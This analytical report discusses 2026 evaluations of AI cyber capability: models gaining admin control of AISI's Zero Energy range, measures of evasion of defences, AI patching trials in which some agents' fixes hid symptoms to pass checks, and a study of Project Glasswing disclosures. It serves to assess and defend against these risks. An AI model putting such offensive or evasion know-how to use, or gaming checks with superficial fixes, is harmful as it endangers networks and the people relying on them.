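Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Zorz (2026) writes in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the security firm SpecterOps helped build it and the NCSC helped review the design. The network has separate areas for ordinary office work, administration and research. Its protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated computer for administrators and software that monitors each machine for signs of attack. The designers didn't plant a route for the models to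 find. They told each model to gain administrative control over the Windows systems in the research area but gave it no hints about how to do so.

The institute tested three OpenAI models.

| Model | Completed runs that reached the goal | Median time per solve | Median cost per solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

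A twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an infrastructure fault. The fastest solve, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median is a better guide to what an attempt costs than those numbers, which many headlines used. Twelve successes in twelve runs make a true success rate below about 78% on this network unlikely (at the usual 95% confidence level).

Both successful models formed hypotheses about how the network's systems behaved, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. According to Zorz, the institute had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. It matters for how defenders plan because many defences work by recognising methods that attackers have used before.

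GPT-5.6 Sol, released only in July 2026, was not a weak model. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that Sol succeeded on average 94% of the time in individual network-attack exercises, against 100% for GPT-6 Astra. On Zero Energy, Sol scored zero and Astra got full marks. This is roughly what one would expect if a range multiplies small differences between models, though the institute adds that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

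In a typical successful attempt, GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times the institute's limit for measuring time horizons. Scores measured under that limit badly understate the model's ability.

The costs cover only use of the model, not the attacker's time or anything spent on choosing a victim and turning stolen access into money. But they are low. At $168 an attempt, an attacker who earned $4,000 from each success would cover the cost of the model even if only one attempt in twenty worked.

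### How far the results carry over to real networks

The institute ran the models with their cyber safeguards disabled. That is the right choice for measuring ability, but the results don't show what a member of the public can do with the released version. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched the model with tighter safeguards than the tested version had, and with extra vetting for people who want broader help with security work. The test conditions are closer to those of an approved user with fewer restrictions, or of someone who has bypassed the safeguards.

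The range had automatic protection on its machines, but no security team, human or AI, that could investigate an alert and disconnect a computer. This is probably the largest difference between the range and a well-run company's network. The median solve took 15 hours, which would give an attentive team a good deal of time to respond. The institute says the test can't show whether a model would avoid detection, keep its access or do real damage on a live network.

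Irregular measured evasion, meaning the ability to act without setting off defences, and found almost no progress from GPT-5.6 Sol, which succeeded 51% of the time, to GPT-6 Astra, which succeeded 52% of the time. Failure matters much more in evasion than in writing exploits, because a model can try again after a failed exploit but may lose its access for good if it sets off an alarm. An intruder with a 52% chance of getting past each of five independent checks would get past all five less than 4% of the time. Real checks aren't independent, and many organisations ignore their alerts, so the attacker's actual odds could be far better.

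A misconfiguration also let the models reach internal systems from the start, although the designers had meant them to break into the outer machines first. The models still had no login details. Thesis9 reports that the institute treats this as equivalent to starting with a foothold inside the network and plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

This weakens the claim that the range had no easy way in, since it had one by accident. It doesn't explain the gap between the models, because GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantage and still failed. A foothold is also a realistic starting point, since many real breaches begin with phishing or abused login details. But the test doesn't show whether the Astra models could have got through the outer machines on their own.

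Other departures from reality are harder to assess. The designers switched off some Windows protections that didn't work well inside a simulation, which made the attack easier. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the systems had only updates released before September 2026 and that the tests of GPT-6.2 Astra ran from 10 to 13 November. The network was therefore at least ten weeks behind on patches. A security engineer might call that a flaw in the test, but many hospitals are also behind on patches.

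The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users. A small network offers an attacker fewer ways in but less to search. The test network also lacked the forgotten servers and old software that build up in real companies and usually make an attacker's job easier. Most organisations now keep much of their data and their login systems with cloud providers, and Zero Energy did not test how a model would fare against those.

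A range can understate the danger in other ways. The models had no internet access. Better supporting software, a larger budget or a skilled person steering the model could improve the results, and the institute didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker. It calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". That is true of the models' ability in this simulation, but a company's defenders could make a real attack go worse.

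Irregular reached a seemingly conflicting conclusion about GPT-6 Astra. It judged that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The disagreement may be mostly about what counts as "hardened". Zero Energy was carefully designed, but it had a misconfiguration, old patches and some protections turned off. A strict evaluator might not count it as fully hardened, though most real networks are in a worse state.

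The NCSC says in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that it is "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, especially those that don't meet the government's recommended security standards. It expects such attacks to be detectable. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* also quotes the centre as warning that the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

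This goes further than the test alone can support, because it also draws on what the NCSC knows about the usual state of British networks. That seems the right way to use a cyber range. The test shows that a model can get through a certain level of protection when nobody opposes it, and someone who knows real organisations then has to judge how many fall below that level.

The centre advises organisations to take systems off the internet if they don't need to be there, retire those that nobody can maintain, and patch the rest within hours. It also says that an organisation's risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date. Patching within hours is demanding. The hospital in the library example took seven weeks, and the London test result doesn't increase its staff. Removing a system from the internet is often more realistic, since it works even if the patch is late.

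### Tests that go out of date

The institute spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and models solved it the first time it was used. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," wrote Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, in a post that Constantin quotes. The fastest solve took five hours. Some reports compared this with the five months, as if the model had done five months of human work, but Thesis9 rightly objects that this compares passing a test with building it. A comparison between models and people would require knowing how long human attackers need to solve Zero Energy.

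The quick defeat does show how hard it is to set a test's difficulty. If time horizons double every 4.7 months, the best models will handle tasks about twice as long by the end of a five-month build. To stay unsolved for another year, the test would need tasks about twelve times as long as those the best models could handle when the build began. Recent models have improved faster than this trend, so even that might not be enough. Models would also score zero on such a test for most of its life, so it couldn't show whether they were getting closer to solving it.

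Zero Energy is an extreme case of this problem. Every attempt failed with a model released in July and every attempt succeeded with the next generation, so the test gave no warning in between. AISI can say that ability has advanced rapidly since April, but it can't quantify how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones, so the two results don't give a rate of progress. Partial scores, like those in ExploitBench or the count of steps in The Last Ones, would have been more useful for measuring progress. They are harder to design for a network with no planned route, because nobody knows the steps in advance.

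OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, about four months after the best model had fully exploited only about half of the benchmark's flaws. OpenAI also tested the model on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, where it scored 39.0%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. On ExploitGym, a larger exploit-writing benchmark, it scored 42.4%.

At least two explanations could account for the gap between 100% on the older flaws and 39% on the recent ones. The model may have learned about the older flaws in training, because their fixes, and often detailed public discussions of them, had been online for months or years. Or the recent flaws may be harder to exploit, for example because Google keeps adding protections. The scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations. The 39% figure is more relevant to the danger in the patch gap,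 since an attacker who wants to get in before people update has to use recent flaws. That rate is still worrying, because an attacker may need only one working exploit.

Rebuilding a benchmark every few months keeps the software flaws it tests newer than the models' training data, and new flaws will not run out soon. But scores from different dates then measure slightly different things. If a model scores 39% on one quarter's flaws and its successor scores 50% on the next quarter's, some of the improvement may come from differences between the two sets of flaws.

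A test is still useful once models always solve it, because they can keep getting faster and cheaper long after that. Both Astra models succeeded in every completed run of Zero Energy, but the newer one took about a third of the time and cost about 60% less. That improvement matters to an attacker who wants to try many targets.

Adding active defences would restore more of the lost difficulty. The institute said after the Mythos Preview results that it was developing ranges with such defences, and Irregular's flat scores for evasion suggest that current models could often fail against them. Results from these ranges would be harder to interpret, however, because they would also depend on how good the defenders were.

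## Controlled tests of how well AI models defend

An attack test can end with an undisputed result, such as control of a research network. Defence is harder to score, partly because it involves several jobs: finding flaws in a program, writing fixes that work, noticing intruders, and stopping them on systems that are in use. Researchers have tested AI models fairly well on finding and fixing flaws in code, but the evidence on catching and stopping intruders is much weaker. A hospital that writes no software most needs help with intruders.

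### Finding flaws

The best controlled evidence comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition that the US defence research agency DARPA concluded in August 2025. Seven teams reached the final, where their systems had about 143 hours to find and fix flaws in real open-source software without human help. The organisers planted 63 flaws, most of them written by hand and modelled on old ones, so that AI models couldn't have memorised the answers in training.

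Together the seven systems found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37% and 25%.

A defender with only one of these systems would have done worse. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), who analysed the final in *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, report that even the winning system failed to run on one of the programs, and that the systems in second and third place stopped working partway through. They think a system that reliably applied basic techniques would have finished in the top three. (Some of these researchers work at Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team.)

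To see how much AI added, they also ran a conventional fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until something breaks. It found 34 of the 63 flaws, including 30 of the 40 in programs written in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. The finalists found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed, often because the input had to follow a complicated format or satisfy several conditions at once. So AI probably made the difference for about a third of the flaws.

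Organisers know how many flaws they planted, so they can count the ones the systems missed. The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these in August 2025, with 11 patches, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, with 12 patches. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the finalists had found another 83 in real software by March 2026. Unplanted flaws are a more realistic test, but nobody knows how many others the systems missed in the same code.

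DARPA's figure of about $152 per task is the average cost of any kind of success, not just a fix, according to Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. Proving that a flaw exists or judging someone else's report also counts. The teams spent $359,000 in total, which would pay for about 2,360 successes at $152 each. That is far more than the number of separate flaws and fixes, so the average probably counts many duplicates. One system produced over 1,200 proofs of the same flaw before it crashed.

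The total comes to about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws that the teams patched. A single defender would probably pay less per flaw, because the seven teams repeated much of each other's work.

The final also tested whether systems could tell real reports from false ones. The organisers sent out 13 alerts about possible flaws, of which 8 were real. Two systems that accepted some alerts and rejected others got 10 and 9 right, while a system that accepted every alert would have got 8. Thirteen alerts are too few for a firm conclusion, but this skill matters a great deal to volunteers like the two in the library example.

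### Writing correct fixes

A fix has to remove the flaw without breaking anything else. The usual automatic test feeds the program the input that triggered the flaw, checks that nothing goes wrong, and then runs the project's tests of normal behaviour. Zhang and colleagues examined how far to trust a fix that passes.

The researchers gave two AI agents a working trigger for each of the 63 flaws. The agents were Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding tool, and MultiRetrieval, a simple agent specialised in security fixes. Both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and each agent had three runs per flaw. Two reviewers then independently examined the fixes that passed all the automatic checks.

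| Agent | Flaws with a fix that passed the automatic checks | Flaws with a fix that reviewers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53 of 63 (84%) | 33 of 63 (52%) |
| MultiRetrieval | 57 of 63 (90%) | 31 of 63 (49%) |

MultiRetrieval did better than Claude Code on the automatic checks but slightly worse after review, because the reviewers rejected 46% of its apparent successes, compared with 38% of Claude Code's.

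Some of the rejected fixes hid the symptom. When a program got stuck in an endless loop, for example, an agent would cap the number of repetitions and leave the cause in place. Others closed one path to the flaw but left another open. Some removed the flaw but changed what the program did, such as one that made an image library produce the wrong colours at the edges of pictures. A few introduced new bugs.

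Running the two agents cost about $341 in total, while the manual review took two person-weeks. If that is typical, cheap models will mostly shift the work from writing fixes to checking them, and the repair backlog will be no shorter unless someone pays people to review the fixes.

People also write bad fixes, but the 7% failure rate mentioned earlier isn't directly comparable with the agents' rate. Maintainers had accepted the human fixes, whereas the agents' fixes had only passed automated checks.

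Claude 3.7 Sonnet is several generations old, and current models would very likely get more fixes right, but it's less clear that the gap between the two columns would close. A stronger model should understand the cause of a flaw better, but a wrong fix could still pass the automatic checks. Repeating the experiment with a late-2026 model would be quite informative and would require little beyond the reviewers' time.

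The finalists' own systems varied even more. According to Zhang and colleagues, 84% of the patches submitted by the winner, Team Atlanta, were correct, as were 79% of those from Trail of Bits, but only 32% and 23% of those from two other teams. The scoring rules partly explain the low figures, since a team with 50% accuracy lost only about 6% of its points on a challenge, whereas a volunteer maintainer would be much less tolerant of incorrect patches.

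One team, Shellphish, got every patch right. Its system ran a fuzzer on each repaired program for five minutes before submitting the patch. This seems a sensible precaution, though Zhang and colleagues think the team's selection of flaws also helped.

Benchmarks of AI repair tend to have the same weakness as the automatic checks. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) note in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that tests of security patching include few cases of ordinary use, so a fix that breaks normal behaviour can go unnoticed. They also list the best scores as of early 2026, which were 78.8% on a well-known benchmark of general software repair and 22.3% on one for security flaws. These scores come from different agents and are now old, but they are a reason not to assume that a model good at fixing ordinary bugs is equally good at fixing security flaws.

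### Detecting intruders

There seems to be no public test of detection comparable to the AI Cyber Challenge. A good one would put an attacker on a busy network, have an AI model watch the activity, and count the intrusions it missed and the false alarms it raised. AISI's ranges don't fill this gap because they had no active defenders.

False alarms matter because hostile activity is rare. Suppose a network produces a million events a day and ten of them belong to an intruder. A detector that flags 99% of hostile events and only 0.1% of harmless ones would raise about 1,000 false alarms and ten real ones a day, so only about 1% of its alarms would be real. A test that used equal numbers of hostile and harmless events would not reveal this problem.

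Most of the available evidence is about AI models as attackers. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites a remark by the NCSC in March 2026 that attacks by the models of the time tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. Irregular has also scored GPT-6 Astra on its ability to evade detection. Neither the remark nor the scores show whether an AI model monitoring a hospital's network would catch more intruders than the software the hospital already has.

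Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, tested a conventional defence by placing firewalls, which filter out suspicious web requests, in front of three vulnerable programs. They write that no AI model got past any of the firewalls, but their results table shows one success each for three models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Either way, the firewalls stopped most of the attempts, but the models tested were much weaker than those of late 2026.

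In AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, AISI and the NCSC list better threat detection as one way AI could help defenders. This is plausible because models can read far more logs than people can, but it is still a proposal. A detector's value depends as much on its false alarm rate as on how many logs it can read.

### Responding on live systems

Another experiment by Liu and colleagues at the Shanghai AI Laboratory comes closest to testing response. They set an attacking agent against a defending agent over five rounds. The attacker broke into a web application and wrote a report explaining how. The defender used the report to change the application's code, restarted the application, and checked that it still ran. Then the attacker tried again. Both sides used the same model, chosen from a group that included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

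Liu and colleagues counted a defence as successful only if the attack failed and the service still worked. This is a good rule, because a defender can stop every attack by breaking the application. If a defender fixes three applications out of ten, breaks six and leaves one vulnerable, it has stopped 90% of the attacks but succeeded in only 30% of the cases.

By the fifth round the defender succeeded 90% of the time, and it never disrupted the service. A comparison group of agents that cooperated, without an attacker, disrupted the service in up to 60% of cases. The contest also used about 18% fewer tokens than cooperation. Liu and colleagues suggest that the defender did better because the attacker's precise reports let it change a few lines and leave the rest of the application alone.

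The result is encouraging about repair, but the attacker told the defender which file was at fault, why, and what input had exploited it. Real defenders rarely get such help, and it meant the experiment didn't test detection. The experiment checked that the service still worked by looking for errors and missing pages, which might well have passed the image library with the wrong colours. The defender also only had to stop an attacker as capable as itself.

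Liu and colleagues don't state how many cases they used. All the rates they report are multiples of 10%, so there may have been as few as ten. Nine successes in ten cases would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 56% to almost 100%.

### Why defenders can't automate as freely

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September 2026 that the difference between attack and defence has more fundamental causes than a shortage of tests. His NCSC post, *One does not simply defend agentically*, starts from the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offensive problems are technical and defensive problems are political. An attacker can usually tell easily whether an exploit works. AI agents do well at tasks like this because they can try something, see that it failed and try again.

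Defenders often have no such signal. If a company blocks a suspicious connection and nothing bad happens, it may have stopped an intruder or there may never have been one. A defender's mistakes also do more harm, because it acts on the systems it is trying to protect, whereas a failed exploit may do an attacker little harm. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) relays Chismon's examples of a patch that takes down remote access and a firewall rule that stops part of the business. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each action and answer for it. He adds that a botched defence that knocks out the company's IT would look much like an attack to some board members.

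An attacker can tell that an exploit worked, but not always whether anyone noticed. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a 2025 espionage campaign in which the attackers' AI model invented results, so people had to check its work. Even so, an attacker can usually make more mistakes than a defender and still succeed.

Chismon offers five factors for judging whether to automate a defensive action: reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. The table applies a plain reading of each factor to two actions at the hospital: summarising threat reports for security staff and blocking a network route at the firewall.

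| Factor | Summarising threat reports | Blocking a firewall route |
|---|---|---|
| Reach (how much the action touches) | The few people who read the summary | Every device and person that uses the route |
| Impact (the harm if it is wrong) | Staff miss a warning or chase a false one | Staff may lose access to scans or records |
| Criticality (the importance of what it touches) | No live system | Possibly systems that patients depend on |
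| Predictability (how well anyone can foresee the effects) | Fairly good, and staff can check the original report | Poor if nobody has a full list of what uses the route |
| Reversibility (how easily someone can undo it) | Easy, unless staff have already acted on it | The rule is quick to remove, but the lost hours are not recoverable |

Summarising is low risk on nearly every line, and Chismon recommends it as a place to start. Blocking a route is rated high risk, but the risk depends on the route. Cutting off a receptionist's laptop affects one person, who can use another machine, but cutting the link between the scanners and the records system could stop the radiology department. A hospital could reasonably let an AI agent disconnect the laptop but forbid it to cut the scanner link.

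These factors concern the risk of acting, and a defender also has to consider the risk of waiting. In a simple version of the choice, an automatic block is worthwhile if

p × damage prevented > (1 − p) × cost of a wrongful block,

where p is the probability that the alarm is real. Suppose a correct block prevents $100,000 of damage. If a wrongful one costs $10,000, p has to exceed about 9%. If it costs $100,000, p has to exceed 50%. The detector in the earlier example, with 1% of its alarms real, wouldn't justify either block, so better detection would make more automatic responses safe.

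Asking a person to approve a block first is often a good compromise. When an attack takes hours, as the ones on Zero Energy did, a ten-minute wait for approval makes very little difference. But if nobody is on duty overnight, the attack may be over before anyone reads the request. Small organisations therefore have the most to gain from automatic response, but they also have the fewest people to fix its mistakes.

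### Fixing code before release

Chismon's argument is much weaker for software makers. A programmer who repairs code before release works on a copy, so a bad fix doesn't disrupt a running system. Success is also fairly clear, because the input that used to trigger the flaw no longer does. An AI agent can try a fix, run the test and start again, much as an attacker does with an exploit. The AI Cyber Challenge relied on this process, which probably helps explain why AI repair has advanced faster than AI response.

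The test gives a clear result but misses some bad fixes, as the reviewers' rejections showed. More checks can catch some of these. Zhang and colleagues found that the more accurate systems tended to test each fix against several triggers, attack the repaired program again, or have a model criticise the fix. All these checks work best for flaws that make a program visibly misbehave. A flaw that lets one patient read another's records may never cause a crash, and no automatic test will catch it unless someone has first specified who may see which records.

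Operators can gain some of the advantage by testing changes on a copy of their network, as large companies already do with updates. But a copy rarely includes all of the real network's old equipment, outside connections and odd working habits, which are the things a firewall change is likely to break. Better fixes from suppliers would help the hospital, but it would still have to install them.

### The UK's Cyber Shield

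The UK government plans to use AI agents to defend government networks and critical national infrastructure. The NCSC set out the project, called Cyber Shield, on 7 July 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*. Futurescot reports that "red" agents would look for weaknesses, while "blue" agents would detect and contain breaches as they happen and fix problems automatically. The agents would not necessarily need human intervention, according to Computer Weekly.

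Two months later, Chismon wrote that this kind of defence was not yet ready to be relied on. That is consistent with Cyber Shield, which is a long-term plan. CPO Magazine reported that the NCSC had not yet answered questions about when it would move beyond a blueprint. The red agents are closer to ready than the blue agents, because they would do work that AI models already do well in tests. The blue agents would have to act on live public services, where a wrongful block could do as much harm as an attack.

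Chismon accepts that nobody yet knows how to make such actions safe enough to automate. The NCSC promised a research agenda on this problem, and in October it added a chapter on AI to its published list of research problems. He advises organisations to keep improving their security in the traditional way rather than wait for AI agents to protect them.

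## A natural experiment: firms given early access to a stronger model

Controlled tests show that AI models can find and repair flaws, but not whether a company that gets a better model ends up with safer software. Comparing the company before and after doesn't settle this, because public models were also improving in 2026 and interest in finding flaws was growing everywhere. A natural experiment is possible when an outside event gives an advantage to one group but not to another, so that the second group shows roughly what would have happened to the first without it. Anthropic's choice of who could use Claude Mythos Preview was such an event.

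### Who got the model

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. The project let twelve launch partners use the model for defensive work on their own and open-source software (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026): Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Palo Alto Networks and Anthropic itself. More than 40 other organisations, which Anthropic did not name, also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks, so its effects could have begun in March.

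On 19 May, IBM (2026) announced that it had joined Project Glasswing. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

Chinese firms could not join at any stage. Anthropic had barred companies under Chinese majority ownership from all its models in September 2025, seven months before the launch. They are a useful comparison group because they remained without the model while firms elsewhere gained access.

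### Comparing growth instead of totals

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (November 2026), by Thomas Mosk of Queen Mary University of London, uses this difference in access. Mosk collected data on 177,104 vulnerabilities published between January 2024 and October 2026, nearly all with a CVE identifier. His main test compares 13 firms that had access (the launch partners and IBM) with 267 Chinese firms, from six months before the launch to six months after.

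Before the launch, the average Glasswing firm disclosed 29 flaws a month and the average Chinese firm fewer than one. Mosk therefore compares how much each group changed, a method called difference-in-differences.

Suppose a firm with access goes from 30 disclosures a month to 90, while a firm without access goes from 4 to 6. The first firm's disclosures tripled, but the second firm's rose by half without the model. If the first would also have grown by half, it would have reached 45. It reached 90, so the estimated effect of access is a doubling:

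effect = (90 ÷ 30) ÷ (6 ÷ 4) = 2.

This comparison works only if both groups would have grown at the same rate without Glasswing. Nobody can observe that, but Mosk found no clear sign that their growth rates had differed in the months before the launch. He also found no effect when he repeated the analysis as if the launch had happened a year earlier.

Mosk's measure understates growth most at small firms. He uses logarithms, and since zero has no logarithm, he adds one to every monthly count. A rise from 1 flaw to 2 then appears as 50% growth, while a rise from 29 to 58 appears as 97%. If the whole industry doubled its disclosures, part of the increase would wrongly look like an effect of early access. Mosk also analysed the raw counts, which avoids the problem, and found a larger effect, roughly a tripling, so adding one doesn't seem to explain the result.

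### Why Chinese disclosure rules matter

Since 2021, China has required software makers to report flaws in their products to a government ministry within two days. It also bars researchers from publishing details before a fix exists, and from sharing them with foreign organisations other than the maker. These rules probably reduce the number of flaws that Chinese firms disclose, but a reduction by a constant proportion would not affect a comparison of growth rates. If the 30 and the 90 in the example were each half the true number, the firm's disclosures would still have tripled.

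If a rule change had led China to hold back more flaws from April 2026, Chinese disclosures would have fallen, and the Glasswing firms would have seemed to gain from their new model. Mosk looked for signs of this and found none. Chinese makers published 62 flaws a month under their own identifiers after the launch, up from 46. Flaws published through independent organisations, which don't need the maker's cooperation, rose from 99 to 123.

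He concedes that public data can't reveal flaws that never reached a public database. Chinese firms may have found many more flaws with their own country's AI models and told only the ministry. In that case the study would correctly measure the gap in disclosure but exaggerate the gap in discovery.

### More disclosures, and no sign of slower repair

Relative to the Chinese firms, the firms with access disclosed about 120% more flaws, or about 36 more per firm each month. Disclosures of high-impact flaws, those that allow more damage than the median flaw, rose by about 150%. Mosk also found that disclosures roughly doubled both for memory errors, which AI finds most easily because they make a program crash, and for faults such as missing permission checks, which no automatic test can confirm.

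Mythos Preview's share of the increase is less clear. Claude Opus 4.6, a public model that Chinese firms also couldn't use, came out in February. When Mosk accounts for that release, the estimated effect of Mythos Preview falls to about 63%, although the estimate based on raw counts barely changes. OpenAI also began a similar partner programme on 7 May, according to Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026). The comparison with Chinese firms therefore partly measures the effect of access to American models in general.

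Mosk's data on who found the flaws support the same conclusion. Flaws credited to a Glasswing firm's staff rose from about 4 a month to 32, which is good evidence that the firms' searches improved. But reports from outsiders, who did not have the model, also rose, from 18 to 54, and access is very unlikely to have caused that increase directly.

As a check, Mosk compared the Glasswing firms with 26 large non-Chinese firms and found an increase of only about 40%. He had to end that comparison in May, before the June expansion, when the effect was still growing. Some of the 26 may already have had the model. But they are more like the Glasswing firms than a Chinese router maker is, so the lower figure deserves some weight.

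The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the claim that Mythos is better at finding flaws than other models "just not true", and objected that Anthropic had not released the details behind its figures. The benchmark scores Mosk cites as evidence of the model's lead don't fully refute his view, because they mostly measure how well models exploit flaws, and a model can be better at exploiting flaws without being better at finding them.

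Repairs did not slow down in the cases Mosk could measure. He used flaws reported by the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that tells software makers about flaws researchers have found and records the date. Relative to other makers, Glasswing firms took no longer to fix these flaws than before, and a slowdown of more than about 13% is unlikely. Versions of Linux that pass on the firms' fixes still took a median of one day to do so.

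However, both measures leave out flaws that have been found but not yet disclosed. In its *Project Glasswing* update of 22 May, Anthropic reported that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in a month, most of them undisclosed, and that checking and fixing had become the bottleneck. Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month across his 13 firms. The two figures cover different groups, but the gap is large enough that many flaws could easily be waiting to be checked and fixed even if repair times are normal for those that are disclosed.

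### Where outside researchers went

Many software makers pay outsiders "bug bounties" for valid reports of flaws. If a maker's own AI model finds the flaws first, outsiders have less to earn. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers who had received credit for at least one flaw in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it than expected, based on a comparison with researchers without that specialism. They reported about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese firms, and they were no more likely to stop working.

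If these researchers did move, firms without the model gained some of its benefit, because more skilled people examined their code. But the percentages make the evidence for a move look stronger than it is. For the researchers who had done most of their work on Glasswing code, the decline was about one flaw every two years. It may also have begun before the launch, since Mosk's monthly figures show some downward drift during 2025. People who had an unusually productive 2024 in one firm's code would tend to find less there later, whatever their competitors did.

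Reports from outsiders to the Glasswing firms tripled, so outsiders as a group did not abandon these firms either. Most of the increase came from people with no credited finds in 2024. A fair reading is that some specialists went elsewhere and were outnumbered by newcomers, who may well have been using public AI models.

### What a falling exploited share means

Attackers also read disclosures, so more of them could help attackers. Mosk therefore checked two catalogues of flaws known to have been used in attacks, one from the US cyber security agency CISA and one from the security firm VulnCheck. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication. After the launch, this share fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms.

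Glasswing also raised the number of disclosed flaws, which is the denominator of the exploited share, so a large drop in the share may not mean a large reduction in attacks. We can use invented totals to show that the share could fall whether attacks go down, stay level or go up.

| | Flaws disclosed | Flaws exploited | Exploited share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 | 14 | 1.4% |
| After, half as many exploited | 2,500 | 7 | 0.28% |
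| After, same number exploited | 2,500 | 14 | 0.56% |
| After, half as many again exploited | 2,500 | 21 | 0.84% |

If attackers exploit 14 flaws in each period, the share exploited falls by 60%, although nobody is safer from attack. If they exploit 21 in the second period, the share still falls by 40%.

Mosk's counts most resemble the row with no change. Attackers exploited about 6.5 of the Glasswing firms' flaws a month within three months of publication, both before and after the launch, while disclosures rose by at least two thirds. Because the counts are small, the three-month estimate, measured against the large non-Chinese firms, is compatible with anything from about 68% fewer exploited flaws to 38% more. Mosk writes that the counts rule out a doubling, which is true for the two-month and three-month windows but not the one-month window.

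The comparison of shares is also fragile. Evidence of attacks on Chinese products takes a median of 175 days to appear, whereas evidence for Glasswing products typically appears by the day of publication. In the main comparison, eight flaws in Chinese products were known to be exploited within three months, against 59 in Glasswing firms' products.

The study finds a similar fall for zero-days. The chance that attackers were already using a Glasswing flaw when it became public fell by about 70% relative to the Chinese firms and by about 60% relative to the large non-Chinese ones. Adding thousands of flaws found by searching code lowers the zero-day share even if criminals use as many zero-days as before, because those flaws usually have no attack behind them, whereas makers often learn of a zero-day because someone has noticed an attack. The fall therefore doesn't establish that the firms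 were getting to flaws before criminals could.

If the firms are finding vulnerabilities before attackers do, the number of zero-days should eventually fall, but so far it hasn't. Mosk points out that attackers had probably developed most of the summer's zero-days before the launch, so any benefit would come late. It would also be hard to detect, because the Glasswing firms have about four zero-days a month, or 24 in half a year, and a fall to 18 could easily be chance.

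Mosk accepts the objection about the denominator. He calls the lower exploited share "dilution" and says that an influx of flaws found by scanning lowers the zero-day share "almost mechanically". In his summary he is more optimistic and says that AI helped defenders fix more flaws before attackers exploited them. That is true in the sense that attackers weren't known to be using the extra flaws. The study leaves open whether they ever would have, which is Rescorla's old question about rediscovery.

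The counts are better evidence against the opposite fear, that a surge in disclosures would cause a surge in attacks. The number of Glasswing flaws with public exploit code rose by about two thirds, roughly in line with disclosures. The new flaws also scored about the same as the old ones on a widely used measure of how likely a flaw is to be exploited. Attackers had more usable flaws to choose from, but there is no sign that they exploited more flaws within three months. They may already have had as many as they could handle, or they may exploit the new ones later.

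### Who and what the study leaves out

Anthropic chose large American firms whose software many others depend on, and most of them have well-paid security teams, so the results may not apply to the two volunteers with their document library. Even among the chosen firms, the gains were uneven. In Mosk's data, Microsoft and Google account for about two thirds of the Glasswing firms' disclosures between June and September, while the Linux Foundation disclosed hardly more than before.

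The number of flaws a firm discloses can also be a very poor measure of the number it finds. Anthropic reported in May that Cloudflare, which runs internet services for other companies, had used the model to find 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mosk counts Cloudflare among the firms without access, and in his data it disclosed no flaws in April or May. Cloudflare may have fixed the bugs in its own services, in which case customers would have nothing to install and Cloudflare would have little reason to issue a CVE. A study of disclosures would miss that improvement. Counting Cloudflare as a firm without access also makes the comparison with large non-Chinese firms less clear, though it doesn't affect the comparison with Chinese firms.

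The study stops when the maker or a Linux distributor releases a fix, so it can't show whether operators such as the hospital installed the extra updates.

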